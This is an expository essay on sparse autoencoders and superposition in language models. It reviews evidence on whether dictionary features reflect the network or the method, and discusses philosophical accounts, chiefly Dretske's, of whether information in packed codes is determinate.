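Some features seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months as points on another. A day's position on its circle has two coordinates, and both are nonzero for nearly every day. A sparse dictionary can describe the same activations using seven columns, one for each day, with only one active at a time. Training the autoencoder for sparsity favours the seven columns over the two coordinates.

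A quantity that varies continuously around a circle has no single correct number of dictionary columns. With one active unit, 20 evenly spaced columns leave up to 2.4% of the activation's squared length unexplained, and 100 columns leave up to 0.1%. A larger dictionary can therefore always reduce the error by using more columns, even though the circle spans only two dimensions.

This could also partly explain why different seeds produce different features. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied similar subspaces, though this does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

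### High scores from nearly random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether the scores that researchers use to judge autoencoders depend on learning the right directions. In one control, each column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

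| Measure | Fully trained | Columns kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions of units | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Predicting a property from one unit | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still lets the columns change direction substantially. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have one of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to it, whereas random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. When the columns could not move, the editing score fell to between 0.55 and 0.56. The rest of the autoencoder still learned in both controls. The results show that good scores are weak evidence for correct directions. The paper presents the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

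The same paper tested artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 neurons and an average of 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. By Donoho and Tanner's formula, basis pursuit can recover only about 14 active features at this size, so even with the true dictionary it would decode many of these inputs incorrectly. TopK's success still shows that the data contained enough information to learn the directions.

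### Separating the network from the method

When different seeds, dictionary sizes or values of L0 produce different features from the same activations, the differences come from the method. Keeping the method fixed and changing the network reveals more about the network. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of the units could still score well. The stable features of the trained model therefore depend on something it learned.

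Chess provides a stricter test because the state of the board is known. According to Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a network that predicts chess moves and used the dictionaries' units to reconstruct the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a random network, which shows that they captured information about the board. They still missed some of what the network represents, since linear probes scored 0.98.

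Interventions provide further evidence. Shi and colleagues report that on a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, trained dictionaries controlled its choice much better than dictionaries with frozen random columns. In Pythia-70M, about 100 autoencoder units accounted for most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But removing the part of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct severely disrupted the model.

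The method may also be why the number of features grows with dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple components. Shi and colleagues report that when the number of available components was varied eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. For comparable methods that learn dictionaries from activations, the number in use grew with dictionary size. The stable count does not prove that these components are the network's true parts, since removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant ones still changed the network's output drastically.

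The chess and intervention results show that trained networks contain structure that sparse dictionaries can find and use. But these results don't establish how many features are active at once, because the researchers had already chosen the sparsity of the autoencoders that produced the tested units.

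## Whether information that depends on background conditions is determinate

Every recovery result for packed codes has depended on something besides the activation, such as a limit on the number of active variables, a distribution of inputs or a researcher's choice of dictionary size. Philosophers have long asked whether a signal can carry definite information when that information depends on background conditions. Their usual examples are fuel gauges, footprints and telephones, but the arguments also bear on neurons that share variables.

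A standard starting point is Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates its central definition. If B is what the receiver already knows, a signal r carries the information that a source s has the property F when

P(s is F | r, B) = 1 and P(s is F | B) < 1

For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left if its reading makes the probability of remaining fuel 1.

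### The shell game and the sparsity limit

Suppose a peanut lies under one of three shells in a shell game, and someone turns over shell 2 and finds nothing. For a player who has already seen that shell 1 is empty, the probability that the peanut is under shell 3 rises from 1/2 to 1. For a player who has not, it rises only from 1/3 to 1/2. The same observation therefore carries the information that the peanut is under shell 3 for the first player but not for the second.

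The code for lemon, mint and smoke works the same way. If each odour is either absent or present at strength 1, the activation (1, 1) can come from smoke alone or from lemon and mint together. A receiver who knows that there is no mint, or that at most one odour is present, can conclude that there is smoke. Either fact rules out the combination of lemon and mint, just as having seen that shell 1 is empty rules out that shell. The statement "at most k variables are active" can therefore serve as B in Dretske's definition. Even the newcomer relies on such a statement, because an empty shell 2 would be no evidence about shell 3 if any number of shells could hide peanuts.

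Dretske does not discuss packed codes, and extending his definition to them reveals a difference. He says that applying the definition repeatedly eliminates the background knowledge, because the player learned about shell 1 from an earlier signal. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests treating the uncovering of both shells as one longer signal, so that the definition no longer refers to what a player knows.

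This is harder to do for sparsity. When there are more variables than neurons, an activation with a sparse explanation also has denser ones, at least if the variables can take negative values. A long series of activations that all fit sparse explanations would be good evidence that the inputs were sparse only if dense inputs would rarely produce such a series, which is another background assumption.

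### Rare possibilities and excluded ones

Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1, partly because with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both. If a layer gives each of 100 features correctly with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the whole list has only a 37% chance of being correct.

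A lower threshold would also stop information from passing along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only 83% likely. Dretske's principle that a copy of a copy should preserve the original information would then fail.

On this definition, the silent neuron of an antipodal pair doesn't carry the information that both features are absent, even when the chance that both are active is only about one in 10,000. Dretske likewise holds that nobody knows before a fair lottery draw that a particular ticket will lose, however many tickets there are.

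The condition is slightly weaker than determinacy relative to a set of admissible inputs, because a probability of 1 allows exceptions of probability zero, such as the rare 2-sparse inputs that three neurons cannot distinguish.

A definition this strict seems to leave hardly any information in the world. For example, a voltmeter's spring might weaken and make the reading wrong. Dretske replies that communication theory always treats some conditions, called channel conditions, as fixed. If every imaginable failure counted as a possibility, no instrument would carry information, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if air molecules counted as contents. Dretske concedes that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding which conditions are stable enough to qualify.

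The answer then depends largely on whether sparsity is a channel condition. A mixture of lemon and mint reaching a healthy nose is ordinary, unlike a weak spring in a voltmeter, which is a fault in the instrument. Dretske's example of twins is a closer comparison. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door does not know that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin Johnny, even though Johnny rarely comes home so early.

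If variables are active independently, a low activation probability makes dense inputs rare but still possible. A strict limit on k, the number of variables active at once, is a stronger claim and needs its own justification.

### Assumptions that an observer supplies

One answer is that the justification comes from whoever is studying the code, so the code's content is relative to that observer's assumptions. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) gives the strongest argument for this view. An experimenter who varies a stimulus and counts a neuron's spikes can work out a code that relates the two. But the code depends on details of the experiment that the spike count does not include, and it has meaning only in terms of things the experimenter already understands.

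On a personal website, Brette adds that Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed on a code. An organism has access only to the receiving end, so it can never compare the signals with a separate record of what caused them.

Brette criticises neural coding in general, and the argument fits packed codes well. Someone has to know x as well as y to write down the dictionary A in y = Ax. In Kadakia and Emonet's model of the fly's sense of smell, the same odour produces different receptor activity after different backgrounds, so a decoder also has to know the background. In a language model, the researcher chooses the average number of active units, and different choices yield different features.

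The main objection is that information can depend on background conditions without depending on an observer. Dretske holds that information is objective even though it is relative to what a receiver knows. Rathkopf, in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, goes further and drops the reference to a knower. In one of Rathkopf's examples, a politician picks one of four prepared speeches at random. The speechwriter in the audience gets exactly two bits from recognising the speech, while other listeners get far more, which makes the amount of information look subjective.

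But information is relative in the same way in systems without beliefs. In Rathkopf's imaginary animal, a sensory neuron has one state for bright light, one for dusk and one for darkness, which occur 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, so the neuron's state carries 1.5 bits about the light. If the motor neuron that receives the signal responds the same way to the states for dusk and darkness, only 1 bit can affect behaviour. Rathkopf calls the remaining correlation idle. A person's hair also moves with the wind, but nothing in the person uses that correlation, whereas crickets use hairs on their legs to detect predators from air movements.

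Rathkopf's real example is H1, a blowfly neuron with an estimated information rate of 81 bits per second. To estimate this rate, researchers must separate signal from noise, which requires knowing what the neuron's activity is for. They have good evidence of H1's function because it responds to horizontal motion, connects to cells that control turning, and is the only such neuron on each side of the fly. For neurons with several functions, or none that anyone can identify, Rathkopf expects that no single estimate will be correct.

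A defender of the observer-based answer can reply that the receiving motor neuron determines which states of the sensory neuron count as different, but not how often each kind of light occurs. If it were bright 90% of the time, the same two neurons would transmit 0.47 bits instead of 1. Someone still has to choose the place and period over which to measure how often it is bright.

Even if we concede this, talk of information need not be empty. Fresco (2021), in *Information, Cognition, and Objectivity*, argues that informational descriptions of the brain can be explanatory even if they assume a mind-dependent notion of information. But the observer-based answer does imply that a packed activation has no content of its own that an observer could get wrong.

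### Sparsity as a fact about the environment

A second answer is that content is relational but objective, because it depends on background conditions but not on an observer. How many odorants a meal releases is a fact about the meal, and how often French texts mention dogs is a fact about French texts. If an animal lives where odours come one at a time, its receptors carry information about those odours whether or not anyone knows it.

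For Dretske, this answer holds only if the relation is lawful. A ringing telephone carries information about whoever dialled its number, but none about a neighbour's telephone, even if the two always ring together by coincidence. By the same reasoning, something must make the inputs sparse, and it is not enough that only sparse inputs have occurred so far.

Two other philosophers relax Dretske's requirement of certainty or universality. Ruth Millikan argues that natural signs can be local. Footprints of a certain shape can be a sign of quail in one wood even if pheasants leave identical prints in another, provided there is a reason for the correlation to continue within the first wood. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) uses exploitable correlations, in which a state carries information about a condition by changing the condition's probability throughout some region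 for a single underlying reason. A silent neuron in an antipodal pair could carry information in this sense, since it makes the absence of both features more probable.

Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin (2006) define information without using probabilities. On their account, a signal carries the information that s is F if the signal would not have occurred had s not been F. In a kitchen where only one odour is present at a time, the activation (1, 1) would not have occurred without smoke, because the alternatives are clean air, lemon or mint. In a kitchen where someone was about to make lemon and mint tea, it might well have occurred without smoke. The admissible inputs are then those that could easily have occurred, and this does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

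Scarantino (2008) objects in *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* that this account denies that a signal carries information in cases where it clearly does. In the shell game, for example, if the peanut had not been under shell 3, it might have been under shell 1, and shell 2 would still have been empty. The counterfactual is therefore false even for the player who has seen shell 1 and can work out where the peanut is.

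These accounts all predate the work on superposition, so none addresses packed features directly. Applied to packed features, they imply that an activation can have a definite content without specifying the sparsity regime, just as a footprint can have a definite content without describing the wood around it.

### Training data, deployment or all possible text

Choosing the environment is difficult because a single event belongs to many classes, and a property can have a different frequency in each. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. It is minor for a wild animal whose surroundings resemble those of its ancestors, but serious for a language model.

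Suppose two neurons of a language model use the odour code for three on-or-off features, so that (1, 1) means either that a text is a recipe or that it is both in French and a question. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Inputs | Recipes only | French questions only | Probability of a recipe given (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| A French help service | 1% | 50% | 2% |
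| All possible text | no frequency | no frequency | undefined |

The network and its activation are the same in every row. What the activation indicates is different.

There is good reason to treat the training data as the right class, because they explain why the weights have the values they do. But a model may go through several stages of training on different data, and it is unclear which data should count. Using the training data also makes content depend on history, so two networks with identical weights and users could carry different information.

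Deployment is the natural choice for someone who wants to know how far to trust a reading today. But under that choice, an activation's content can change overnight when a new group of people starts using the model.

Considering all possible texts avoids both problems but makes sparsity hard to defend. A person can write a text specifically to activate many features at once, and the set of all possible texts has no natural frequencies. Garg and colleagues define each feature as a function of the input text, so it has a value on every text whether or not any model exists. They still usually require recovery only on k-sparse inputs, based on the intuition that any piece of text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts.

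The best reply is that a claim can be relative to a class without being arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet a car's speed relative to the road is a fact. Likewise, 91% and 2% can both be correct. The 91% figure helps explain how the network came to treat (1, 1) as a recipe, and the 2% figure is a reason not to rely on (1, 1) at the help service. Millikan's and Shea's conditions also rule out some classes, because they require the correlation to hold throughout the class for a reason.

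Determinacy depends less on the choice of class than probability does. The frequencies of inputs can change without affecting determinacy, as long as no input outside the admissible set appears. If French questions never occur, (1, 1) determines that the text is a recipe, no matter how common recipes are.

But even the set of admissible inputs can be ambiguous. The encoder unit for feature 1 was trained without examples containing both features 1 and 3. It was right if the admissible inputs are the training combinations, but wrong if they are all 2-sparse inputs. Its correlation with feature 1 had held because someone had withheld that pair, which was no longer the case once the pair was included.

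The environmental answer therefore gives many objective contents, one for each suitable class, but does not by itself single out one as the content the activation carries.

### What later layers read

The network itself might determine that choice. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1) from the odour code. It outputs 0 for lemon or mint alone and 1 for smoke alone, so it detects smoke as long as odours occur one at a time. The bias of −1 builds that assumption into the network. A third answer is therefore that an activation's content is whatever the system's later stages read from it, regardless of which inputs an observer has in mind.

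This has the advantage of being testable, because a researcher can change the activation and see how the output responds. It also fits Rathkopf's definition, which requires a receiver whose function is to exploit the correlation. Much of what an activation determines would then not count as content, since one fixed linear map can read far fewer features than sparse optimisation can recover.

The condition would be too generous if it counted whatever a later stage could read, as a theorem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows. Hänni and colleagues prove that, if few inputs are active, a single untrained layer of neurons with random weights is likely to make the conjunction of every pair of on-or-off inputs linearly readable. For a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

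Four neurons show how this is possible. Let the first compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the third ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) and the fourth ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The readout adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts the others and halves the result:

½(n₁ − n₂ − n₃ + n₄)

If both features are on, the four activities are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the readout is 1. If only the first is on, the activities are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the readout is 0. The readout is also 0 if only the second is on, or if neither is on and every neuron is silent. The readout therefore equals "x₁ and x₂" exactly.

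A layer with many random neurons has a separate readout of this type for each pair of inputs, so 1,000 features give 499,500 such conjunctions. The sign of each neuron's coefficient depends on whether the neuron's weights on the two inputs have the same sign. When one input is off, its weight has no effect on the neurons' activities, so positive and negative coefficients are equally likely and the terms tend to cancel.

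The random layer does not compute these conjunctions for any purpose, and no later stage has to read them. If readability were enough for content, an untrained network would represent nearly half a million conjunctions by accident. Hänni and colleagues conclude instead that real networks may well use constructions like theirs, because random weights already come close. They do not argue that information can be readable without being used, but this follows from the theorem if representation requires a user.

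They make a related distinction between two ways a feature can be readable. In the weaker sense, a linear readout separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, but perhaps by only a tiny margin. Two features may each be readable in this sense although no further layer of the ordinary kind makes their conjunction readable. In the stronger sense, the readout is close to the true value on every input, and a layer can combine two such readouts. Shi and colleagues likewise note that a network need not use a feature just because people can describe it well in words.

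So the third answer has to require actual use. Evidence for use comes from interventions. In one, removing the unit for the word "short" greatly reduced a model's preference for the correct first letter. But several later stages may read the same activation in different ways, with different biases and for different purposes, in which case it has no single reading. Rathkopf's remark about neurons with several functions applies here too.

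The other problem is deciding what counts as an error. The unit with bias −1 responds to smoke and also to lemon with mint. It could represent smoke and sometimes be wrong, or it could equally well represent "smoke, or lemon with mint" and always be right. The wiring is the same under both descriptions. If the unit's activity makes an animal flee, fleeing from tea with lemon and mint is a mistake only if the unit's function is to detect fire.

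Dretske's account of belief gives one way to determine that function. On this account, the content of an internal structure is the kind of information it developed to carry during learning, so a later instance can have that content and be false. If the animal learned to flee because smoke had meant fire, the unit represents smoke. Dretske had organisms in mind, but the idea extends naturally to trained networks. It makes the third answer more precise by bringing back the training environment, which again raises the question of which data and which stage of training count. Shea's theory combines the two answers in a similar way, since it appeals to correlations that explain how a system succeeds at its tasks.

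### Whether there is a definite list of features

All of these answers assume that there is a list of variables and explain how an activation comes to carry their values. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether there is such a list. Smith accepts the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions in activation space, but disputes the much stronger claim that a complete catalogue of simple, understandable features would describe everything the network does.

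One argument is that the world does not divide into simple concepts in a unique way. "Dog" might be a basic concept or a compound of all the breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide whether "greyhound" is simpler. Smith also imagines a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of nine directions, one for each combination, explains the activations as well as a dictionary of six, one for each colour and one for each shape. Smith regards the larger dictionary as a form of memorising that misses the structure.

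Smith's other arguments concern variables that no such catalogue would describe well. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. Some knowledge may have no variable of its own. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing an explicit rule for doing so, because many of its parts together produce legal moves. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

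Smith also argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and may change with context. A label that is right for one computation may therefore be wrong for another. In small language models, for example, some directions marked whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular kind of sentence, but the inputs that activated them most strongly over the whole dataset suggested a narrower role.

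The strongest objection is that dictionaries are not a free choice. If the inputs are sparse, varied enough and free of unfavourable dependences, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its columns, by theorems of Hillar, Sommer and Garfinkle. Many features also reappear when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different starting point. The six directions also have an advantage over the nine, because a decoder with directions for red and triangle can describe a red triangle even if none has ever occurred, while a catalogue of observed combinations would have no entry for it.

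These points show that some dictionaries are better than others, but not that every network has exactly one correct dictionary. The uniqueness theorems assume that the number of columns is known or at least limited, and that the number of active variables is limited. They fail to separate variables such as dog and animal, because dog is never active without animal. The argument from new combinations also depends on how the network treats those combinations. Six directions describe the network's behaviour better if it responds to a red triangle as it does to other red things and other triangles, but nine may be better if it has learned a special response to each combination. A network could do the first in some contexts and the second in others.

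The theory of recovery cannot settle this dispute because it takes the list of features as given. Garg and colleagues count any numerical function of a text as a feature. The model that Shi and colleagues use likewise starts with the features and their joint distribution, so the target of recovery is definite. Smith questions where such a list would come from in a trained network.

### What packing adds

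Probabilistic information depends on a distribution whether or not variables share neurons. Suppose a feature has its own noisy neuron that fires on 95% of inputs with the feature and 5% of inputs without it. If the feature is present half the time, a response makes it 95% likely to be present, but if it is present only 1% of the time, the same response makes it 16% likely. Someone might conclude that packing raises no new question and the reference-class problem is simply a problem about evidence.

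Information does generally depend on input frequencies, but packing changes that dependence, including how repetition affects it. If the rare feature stays present and the noise is independent each time, three responses in a row raise its probability from 1% to nearly 99%, because more observations outweigh the starting frequency. In the packed code, recipes and French questions both produce (1, 1) with certainty, so the activation favours neither, and presenting the same text a thousand times leaves the probability where the input frequencies put it.

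Without noise, a neuron dedicated to one variable determines that variable's value whatever inputs are allowed. A linear code with more variables than neurons can't do this for all its variables, even if the activations are exact. Determining all of them requires some restriction on the inputs, because there are fewer measurements than variables.

To interpret the noisy dedicated neuron, a receiver needs to know how often the neuron's feature occurs. To interpret (1, 1), the receiver also needs to know how often French and questions occur together, although neither is related to recipes. A change in one part of the environment can therefore alter what an activation indicates about an apparently unrelated part. The number of neurons needed for recovery also depends on the joint distribution of all the variables.

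Packed codes can still carry determinate information. If the environment contains no French questions, (1, 1) determines that the text is a recipe. But packing makes facts about the environment necessary for interpreting even noiseless signals, whereas without packing they only help to interpret noisy ones.

### Uncertainty about values and about variables

These arguments involve two kinds of uncertainty. One is uncertainty about values, as when someone who observes (1, 1) is unsure whether the text is a recipe or a question in French. The text determines the answer, and a person can check by reading it. Better evidence, a narrower environment or a second group of neurons can reduce this uncertainty, and it makes sense to assign probabilities to the alternatives.

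A researcher may also be unsure whether the network's variables are three colours and three shapes or nine coloured shapes. Examining the input does not help, because a red triangle fits both descriptions. Even knowing every input, activation and weight might not settle the question. In artificial data generated from a known dictionary, there is a right answer, and probabilities again make sense. In a trained network there may be no right answer, in which case the probability that a dictionary is the true one has no clear meaning.

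The observer-based and environmental answers mainly address the first uncertainty, and Smith's arguments address the second. The two uncertainties are connected because sparsity is defined only after someone has chosen the variables. For example, suppose a code has six neurons, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and the picture shows a single figure. If the variables are colours and shapes, the picture has two active variables, and the code has no superposition because each variable has its own neuron. If the variables are combinations of colour and shape, the same picture has one active variable, and the code represents nine variables with six neurons.

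The choice of variables also affects which values are determinate. Suppose each neuron's activity equals the number of figures with its preferred colour or shape. A red triangle with a blue square then gives the same activity as a blue triangle with a red square, as in Klindt and colleagues' example of summed directions. The amounts of red, blue, triangle and square are determinate in both pictures, however many figures are allowed. The nine combinations of colour and shape are determinate only if some rule, such as a limit of one figure at a time, excludes at least one of these pictures.

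This complicates the claim that sparsity is a fact about the environment. Chemistry provides a list of molecules, so the number of molecules in an odour mixture is objective, even if an animal would do better to recognise whole blends. No science yet provides a comparable list of features for a language model. The number of features in a text is objective only relative to such a list, and the network may not determine what the list is.
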